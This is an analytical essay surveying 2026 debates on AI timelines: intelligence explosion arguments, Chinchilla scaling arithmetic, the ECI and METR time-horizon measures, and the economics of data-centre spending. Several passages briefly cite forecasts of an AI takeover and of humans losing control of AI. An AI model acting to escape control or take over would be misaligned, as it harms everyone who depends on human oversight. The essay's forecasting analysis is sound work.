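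Narayanan does not rule out a sudden change. In a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said his framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He was more cautious than in the 2025 essay, in which he and Kapoor rejected a "fast takeoff" and saw no need to plan for one. The first item on the November article's research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. The authors still doubt the usual forecasts of it, partly because their own early tests found that AI agents could not yet carry out open-ended research.

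The limits in the table also apply mainly to uses of AI that need somebody's consent. A hospital has to agree to install a diagnostic system and patients have to accept it, whereas a cyberattack doesn't need the victim's agreement. Christiano's forecast of an AI takeover likewise doesn't depend on businesses reorganising first. Slow adoption would therefore do more to delay the benefits of superintelligence than to protect people from it.

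Slow adoption could still hold back capability in two ways. First, if customers are slow to find profitable uses, companies will have less money for the next model, the danger Russell sees in the boom. Second, models may need to be in use before they can improve. Narayanan argues that they have learned what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. This would seriously limit AI's progress in work such as management or nursing. It would matter much less if Christiano is right that training inside a data centre could be enough for superintelligence.

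### The debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil accepts much more of the case for rapid change than Narayanan does, and he disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo mainly about capability. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind and used to work at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. In the debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

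They differ mostly over what Patel's transcript calls a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Better AI finds more efficient ways to use them, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues through many tenfold improvements before it stops. Erdil gives the example of ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, and in the discussion he gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

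Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he allows it could take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot. He thinks the weaknesses that sceptics stress, including the need for so much data, would "melt away relatively quickly" as automated researchers worked on them. Erdil questions both how soon automated researchers will exist and what they could achieve without more chips and more real data.

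Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Combined with his 20%, this implies a less gradual future than it might seem to. If AI that beats every expert would soon lead to full automation, these estimates imply roughly a 10% chance a year of getting there before 2029, and about 4% a year from then until 2040. He thinks an explosion is unlikely, but more likely in the next two years than in a typical two years of the 2030s.

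He has also shortened his forecast. In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview, about two years after the release of ChatGPT, Patel asked him why the full automation of remote work would take another 30 years. He also took part in an Epoch AI podcast about whether AI will transform the world through superhuman researchers or by taking over everyday tasks across the economy. The podcast covers the reasons for his longer timelines and Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find hard what people find easy, such as common sense or picking up a cup. The paradox is a strong argument against full automation by 2029, but a weaker one against superhuman AI researchers, which would need only the skills of one profession.

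Patel says the two agreed on more than he had expected. Neither thinks the gap between 20% and 50% is very large, and both say a serious plan is needed at either number. They want the United States to stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary to make superintelligence go well. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause development, and they disagree about whether the good behaviour of most current models suggests that much more powerful ones will treat people well. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially.

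How their predictions for 2027 turn out should provide some early evidence of who is right. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. If companies fully automate AI research and progress then speeds up only a little, Erdil's doubts about the software loop will look right even if his dates were too late.

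### Whether an explosion is the right thing to argue about

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the rise of cheap solar power and batteries, makes a more quantitative case against an imminent intelligence explosion. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, an improvement worth 100 points now leads to a further 10 to 20, which lead to another 1 to 4, and the effect soon dies away. AI would still get better as people added chips, money and ideas, but it could not keep accelerating through its own improvements alone.

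In Smith's summary, Naam's reasons are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability speeds research up by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but that was already doubtful by November. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who share his doubts about an explosion, found that progress had accelerated but that each further step cost more, and METR found a marked acceleration at Anthropic. Naam could still be right about how strong the feedback loop is, because AI can speed research up a good deal without the loop sustaining itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

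*Lossy self-improvement*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar forecast on practical grounds. It accepts that models will become central to building their successors and that large, destabilising changes are coming within a few years. But it expects the trend to be closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and compute to a problem also adds repetition and wasted work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies possible paths between steady exponential growth and a runaway, in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

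The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that this debate deserves so much attention. In his preface he called himself agnostic about the explosion, but said that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He wrote that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" with or without an explosion in 2027. By November, he had come to doubt that discussions of AI safety should centre on whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether a slowdown could prevent it.

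Smith makes a good point about where AI is heading. Steady growth at the present rate could produce machines far beyond human ability within 15 years, so refuting the explosion does not rule out superintelligence. But the speed still matters for safety. With 14 years' warning, governments could pass laws and replace the ones that failed, and researchers could study each generation of models before the next one arrived. A six-month explosion would give them little chance to do either.

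### What a sceptic can still claim

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tries to define a scepticism that takes recent progress into account. He breaks the case for imminent superintelligence into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce machines far more capable than any human, and those machines will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each prediction covers the direction of change, its speed and its scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments count only against the predicted speed and scale.

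By Williams's standard, a responsible sceptic can argue that self-improvement will be slower than enthusiasts expect, that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and that society will change more gradually. Williams knows of no decisive argument for any of these claims. He also thinks a responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss models as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or suppose that human abilities rest on something no machine could copy. He concludes that sceptics must allow that they may be wrong, and that societies should give this possibility a lot of weight when they decide what to do. Erdil, for example, is a sceptic but sees a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years, which is almost as much reason to prepare as an enthusiast has.

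Sceptics argue that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. This is a sensible starting point, but the evidence has been building up. In the week Williams published his essay, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof makes superhuman intellectual work seem less far-fetched. It is much weaker evidence that the whole economy could change within a few years, and on that question the argument from history keeps most of its force.

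### How much room there is above the human level

Erdil, Naam and Lambert all address capability, but they mostly dispute when and how suddenly machines will surpass people. Even Erdil's median of 2040 falls well within the "coming decades" of Russell's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that superintelligence is incoherent as people usually conceive it. If correct, this less familiar argument would count against superintelligence at any date.

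Narayanan gives part of the reason in his slides, where he divides the limits on human performance into three kinds. In chess the limit is computation, so a machine that calculates more can go far beyond any person. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, and an email a thousand times better than a good one may not exist. In medical research the limit is knowledge, so even a more intelligent machine has to wait for experimental results. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess. If he is right, AI could match the best people at nearly everything but be only a little better than them at most of it.

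This is plausible for many single tasks but less convincing for large projects. A machine that writes no better than a good lawyer could still read every document in a case overnight and prepare for every argument the other side might make. A thousand copies of a good scientist could choose better experiments, even if each experiment took as long as before. People also can't easily tell in advance which tasks leave little room for improvement. Before 2026, someone might reasonably have thought that the deepest problems in mathematics, like writing, depended on insight and that extra calculation would help little.

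## How much capability more computing power buys

Developers can forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's error in predicting text, but forecasting what the model will then be able to do is much harder. People can therefore disagree about whether scaling still works if they judge the same progress by different measures, such as prediction error, test scores or the length of the tasks a model can finish.

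### The Chinchilla formula

OpenAI researchers published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They extrapolated from the early stages of training, which biased their advice towards large models trained for too few steps, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models and fitted a new formula to the results:

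L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the loss, or prediction error. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities.
- **N** is the number of parameters, and **D** is the number of tokens in the training data.
- **E** is the irreducible error. It would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
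- **A** and **α** describe the error that comes from having too small a model, and **B** and **β** the error that comes from having too little data. The larger the exponent, the faster that error shrinks.

The team used its findings to train a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so Chinchilla's reducible error is:

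406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 0.247

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. To use ten times as much compute, a developer could multiply both the model's size and its data by √10, or about 3.16. That gives 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and the reducible error becomes 0.0564 + 0.1182, or about 0.175. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of it. The total error falls by less than 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86, because most of it is irreducible.

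The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results by reading the position and colour of each point in one of the DeepMind team's charts. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 tokens of data per parameter, although the DeepMind team had used 20. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. They had also rounded the exponents too much. The corrected fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which agrees with the ratio of 20.

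| Training compute | Reducible error (published constants) | Reducible error (corrected constants) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Chinchilla | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| 10 times | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| 100 times | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 times | 0.088 | 0.046 |

Enthusiasts and sceptics can both find support in this table. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about the same share of the remaining error, so a company can estimate what a larger model will gain before paying for it. Few research projects are so predictable. But each successive increase also costs more and reduces the error by less. If the original run cost $10 million, then on the published constants the next $90 million would cut the error by 0.072. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion would cost a hundred times as much and cut the error by only 0.036, half as much.

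The formula works best as a guide to dividing a compute budget between model size and data. When α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant at every scale, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. Companies often train a smaller model on more data than this ratio recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. The formula is less good at predicting the error of models much larger than those it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the two groups of models widened. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting could lead to significantly different conclusions.

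### Why prediction error is not capability

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. The tenfold increase in compute raises this to about 15.5%. That improvement would have little value if it were spread evenly across all tokens.

Accurate prediction usually matters more on some tokens than others. Much of any text is either words that a small model already predicts well or details that no model could guess. A mathematical proof may depend on one minus sign among hundreds of tokens, but the loss gives that sign no more weight than a comma. Researchers therefore treat the loss as only a rough indicator of capability. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls it an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and notes that the Chinchilla team also checked its conclusions on such tasks directly.

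Small gains in accuracy can also let a model complete much longer tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. It has an even chance of completing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets the model do jobs ten times as long. Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, so the arithmetic isn't exact, but it shows how the length of tasks a model can do can grow exponentially even as gains in accuracy shrink.

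Genewein and colleagues think progress could be linear, exponential or anything in between. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, capability would grow linearly if each equal gain requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, and exponentially if capability is proportional to effective compute.

There may be no fact that settles how much capability more computing power adds. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims of "exponential" progress or a "wall" need a scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He thinks no such scale exists for AI. The same series of models could show diminishing returns in loss and exponential growth in task length, and both graphs could be accurate. Researchers can still ask whether models can do a particular job, or whether progress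 on one consistent measure has sped up.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test becomes useless for tracking progress once the best AI models answer nearly every question correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale that can cover several years. Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the results to estimate each AI model's capability and each test's difficulty. The expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for weak models, rises through the middle and levels off near 100%. Each test therefore distinguishes best between models on the steep part of its curve. An AI model needs results from at least four tests to receive an ECI score.

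The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. It is meant to be linear, so a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. However, an equal rise in the index does not mean an equal rise in economic value or anything else people care about.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
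| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis also found that the pace of progress roughly doubled, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but dated the change slightly earlier, to April 2024.

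If the straight-line trend since September 2024 had continued, it would have reached 168 by 12 November 2026, and the next record would have had a 90% chance of falling between 164.5 and 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. That result alone could be luck. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days, which makes luck less likely, but two models released in the same month are still weak evidence of a new, faster trend.

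The index shares the weaknesses of the tests that go into it. Developers can train for well-known tests, which makes a model look more capable than it is. Scores also change as Epoch adds data; GPT-6 Astra's rose from an initial 166 to 169. A single score also hides differences in a model's ability across fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when Astra's overall score was 166, it scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

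More seriously, a high score does not guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability by how long a task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on a set of tasks. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, and the agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The formula in METR (2026) is equivalent to:

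chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task. If β is smaller, the agent reaches 80% only on even shorter tasks. The 12 hours is how long a person would take, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

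*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks and found a faster recent trend, with a doubling about every 131 days since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from The Information according to which, by November, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. That doubling time is roughly consistent with the growth from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings, and the two models came out 17 months apart, which is one doubling every 3.8 months.

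The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that in February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a person would need. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still wrote in the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

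The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, that could distort the doubling time too, but this remains untested.

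Equal multiples of task length can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, for AI, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while growing from 30 minutes to five hours takes a great deal. Some of the early growth in horizons was probably easier than it looked, but this doesn't apply to the recent doublings, which were all above 30 minutes.

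The most important limitation is that METR's main set of tasks consists of self-contained jobs with clear instructions that a computer can mark. The people it times are new to the project, so they are slower than an employee who knows it well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do worse on messier tasks and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

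The November update included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, the futurist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, tries to measure how much these differences matter. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting index points into hours, which relies on a rough rule that five points equal one doubling, but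 the gap seems too large for the conversion alone to explain.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, they would reach any given length about 18 months later, and Naam's finding would only push back the dates in most forecasts. But he also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. Four months is too short to establish a growth rate, but if the difference persists, extending METR's graph will increasingly overstate what AI can do at work.

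### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining. Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow an unusually clear comparison. DeepSeek released an ordinary model, V3, in December 2024, and a month later released R1, which it made by giving the same base model further reinforcement learning. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7. That 6.6-point gain is more than models without reasoning had been gaining in a year, and it took only a small fraction of the compute DeepSeek used for pretraining.

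Such gains were cheap partly because companies had been spending so little on reinforcement learning. They could multiply a small budget by ten several times before it became a large part of the total. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the gains could not stay cheap. He used OpenAI's published charts of its early reasoning models' results in a mathematics competition to estimate that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute helped about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. Each new GPT generation had taken about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. He guessed that an equally large improvement would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, or a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

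There is good reason to expect this inefficiency. Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while simple reinforcement learning gives it only one score at the end of a task. As tasks get longer, each score takes more compute to produce but still contains very little information about what the model did right or wrong.

Ord's exact figures deserve less confidence than his general argument, because they come from a few charts about one competition and a better training method could change them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tested how training methods affect the gains from compute in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that performance followed a predictable S-shaped curve as they added compute. Some design choices only made a model approach its ceiling faster, while others raised the ceiling.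 The predictability is encouraging for companies, because researchers can test a method with little compute and predict how it will perform with more. The results also partly support Ord, because each method eventually approached a ceiling on a given set of tasks.

AI progress continued without a slowdown in the year after Ord's essay, although his argument might have led people to expect one. The best ECI score rose from about 150 in October 2025 to 174 in November 2026. Companies don't publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from more reinforcement learning, better training tasks or improvements elsewhere. But the arithmetic behind Ord's warning still holds. The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow faster than total compute only while it was a small part of the total.

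Ord has also stressed a different problem with inference compute, which is that a company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time somebody asks a question. The extra reasoning can improve performance a great deal. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the ECI, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a version designed to answer quickly, scored 143.6. The difference equals about a year of progress, although OpenAI may also have trained the two versions differently.

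Adding still more reasoning has brought much smaller gains. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use extra compute on each question, beat the ordinary versions on the ECI by 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Even the largest gain represents only about 11 weeks of progress, and all are within the margin of error. The increase from model to model suggests that newer models may make better use of extra compute. The ECI may also understate the value of extra compute, since many of its tests are short questions, which give a model much less to work on than a hard proof or a large program.

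The main reply to worries about cost is that prices fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. A method too expensive for ordinary use may therefore become affordable within a year or two. But the newest abilities do not become cheap, because the best models keep using more compute as each unit gets cheaper. A company may accept the expense to solve a famous mathematical problem or do research that improves the next model, but the price could determine whether anyone uses the ability for help with a tax return.

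### How much of the progress comes from compute

Better algorithms have contributed about as much as additional compute. Training compute grows fourfold a year, and Genewein and colleagues report estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to sixfold a year. Effective compute grows by the product of these two factors, so their contributions are compared using logarithms. By that measure, compute accounts for 56% of the growth if algorithms improve threefold a year and 44% if they improve sixfold.

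This division allows a rough estimate of how fast AI would improve if spending on hardware stopped growing. Chips would still become about 1.5 times as cost-effective each year, so training compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of fourfold. If the ECI rises by the same amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and algorithms keep improving at their present rate, progress would slow from 14 points a year to between 8 and 10.

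The true slowdown would probably be larger, because algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Some improvements may also work only at large scale, so nobody would have discovered them with smaller computers.

The term "algorithms" is also broad here. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually measure how much less compute a new method needs to match an older result, and better training data can reduce that compute more than a better network can, as in the study that Patel paid for. DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 counts almost entirely as algorithmic progress because it needed so little additional compute, even though companies later spent heavily to take the same idea further. "Scaling" and "new ideas" are therefore less separate in practice than in most arguments about AI.

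### Whether scaling hit a wall

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that month that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion, a very large and expensive model, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Many people took its reception as proof that scaling had reached its limit.

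GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, about two points above the trend for models without reasoning, so pretraining was still bringing improvements at roughly the old rate. But the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, scored 142.7. A company choosing between pretraining and reasoning would put its next dollar into reasoning. Sutskever was right that pretraining alone was no longer the best way forward, but the people who concluded that AI progress was about to stall were wrong.

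Claims that progress had hit a wall returned in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users. Its score of 150.0 was almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models, which was at 150.1 that day. Expectations had risen faster than the trend, partly because people compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, even though OpenAI had already released most of the improvement between them in o1 and o3. Russell's remark about a plateau came four months later, and the best score has since risen by about 19 points.

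The Chinchilla formula predicts that each tenfold increase in compute will reduce error by less than the one before, but that error will keep falling. Someone who looks only at the latest and most expensive model could easily mistake these smaller gains for a wall in pretraining. A shortage of text, chips, power or money could impose a real limit, but the formula doesn't account for such shortages.

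This history gives reasons both to trust the trend in capability and to doubt it. One reason to trust it is that it survived a change of method. Forecasters who extended the trend did better than those who saw that pretraining was becoming too expensive and assumed that nothing would replace it. Even Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, was too cautious when she used the trend. In January 2026 she forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra had reached roughly 40 hours by the autumn.

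The trend is less reliable because it doesn't follow from a scaling law. It combines gains from pretraining with gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and it will continue only if these methods keep producing gains or something else replaces them. AI's contribution to research might be the next source of growth, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that it has already begun to help. Anyone who extends the trend for another year is mostly assuming that current methods can still produce gains, while extending it to 2035 means assuming that researchers will find several replacements in time.

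Small differences in the growth rate also matter a great deal over a few years. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, 50 times GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will be able to complete well-specified projects that would take a person a year in the spring of 2028. If the doubling time returns to seven months, its average from 2019 to early 2025, that will happen around the end of 2029. Both dates would be later for ordinary office work, where Naam finds much shorter horizons.

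## Whether the spending can continue

Any forecast that extends the recent trend in AI assumes that companies will keep buying much more compute every year. Russell thinks there is a 75% chance that investors will lose patience first. Companies might also run short of chips, electricity or training text, or governments might make them slow down. Some of these events would barely delay progress, while others could set it back by years.

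### What the companies spend and earn

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. For example, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to its cloud business.

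The companies have given no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. For later years there are only projections. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports a projection that the same four companies and Oracle will spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Spending would therefore grow by about 25% in 2027 and then stay flat, whereas the estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year assumes that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year.

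Until recently these companies could pay for data centres out of their profits, but this is becoming harder. Over the past year their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. About a third of the capital spent on AI now comes from debt, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026).

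The clearest figures on AI revenue come from Anthropic, which published its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. The company amended its prospectus (S-1) on 2 November to add third-quarter results. The table uses figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
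|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but growth has slowed even in dollars. The company added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the spring and $5.4 billion in the summer. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) explains that $94 billion of the company's widely reported $104 billion net loss for the first nine months was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements.

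Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It can afford this for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised a record $81.3 billion from its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). To make the later payments, it will need to keep growing. Anthropic owes about $121 billion of the total to Google's cloud business, so if its sales fall short, some of Google's will too.

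### What the hardware has to earn

The argument that AI is a bubble rests on a calculation like the one a bank uses to set mortgage payments. If a company invests an amount P in hardware that lasts n years, and its investors want a yearly return of r, the hardware has to bring in this much each year:

yearly income = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The five companies are investing $800 billion in 2026. Google reports that its servers generally have useful lives of six years, and Gartner (2026), a research firm, assumes a required return of 12%. On those figures, recovering the investment and earning that return would take a yearly income of 800 × 0.12/(1 − 1.12⁻⁶), or $195 billion. This estimate depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts.

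| Life of the hardware | Yearly income needed from $800 billion |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $333 billion |
| 4 years | $263 billion |
| 6 years | $195 billion |
| 10 years | $142 billion |

Buildings last longer than servers. Google puts about 35% of its technical investment into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the other companies invest the same share in data centres and the buildings last 20 years, the $195 billion falls to $164 billion.

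A more serious problem is that old chips have to compete with new ones. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute every year, a new chip in six years will do about 11 times as much per dollar as one bought today. If the rent for an old chip falls accordingly, by a third a year, the $800 billion has to earn about $380 billion in its first year to make up for low earnings later. So far a shortage of compute has kept rents from falling like this. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss partly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

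These sums are the income left after paying for electricity, staff and repairs. If those costs take half of sales, the 2026 investment alone requires about $390 billion of sales a year for six years. If the companies also invest $1 trillion in each of the next four years, by 2031 they will need about $1.2 trillion of income a year, or $2.3 trillion of sales. That is 34 times Anthropic's current sales, which are running at about $68 billion a year.

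Other companies also sell AI, and Google and Meta use it to sell advertising, so the true gap is smaller. Growth could close much of it. If Anthropic's revenue tripled over the next year, doubled the year after, and then grew by 50% and 25% in the following two years, it would reach about $760 billion a year by autumn 2030. Those rates are far below its recent growth, but few companies that large have ever grown nearly as fast.

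Gartner calculates a larger gap. It estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their investment, financing costs and a 12% return, and it expects no more than $3.6 trillion. This calculation requires owners to recover nearly everything by 2030, including the cost of servers bought that year. Gartner's *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) forecasts spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. If the cost of each year's hardware were spread over six years, and the hardware began to earn the year after its purchase, owners would need about $3.2 trillion of income by the end of 2030. Revenue of $3.6 trillion would still not be enough after running costs, but the shortfall would be perhaps $1.4 trillion instead of $4.9 trillion.

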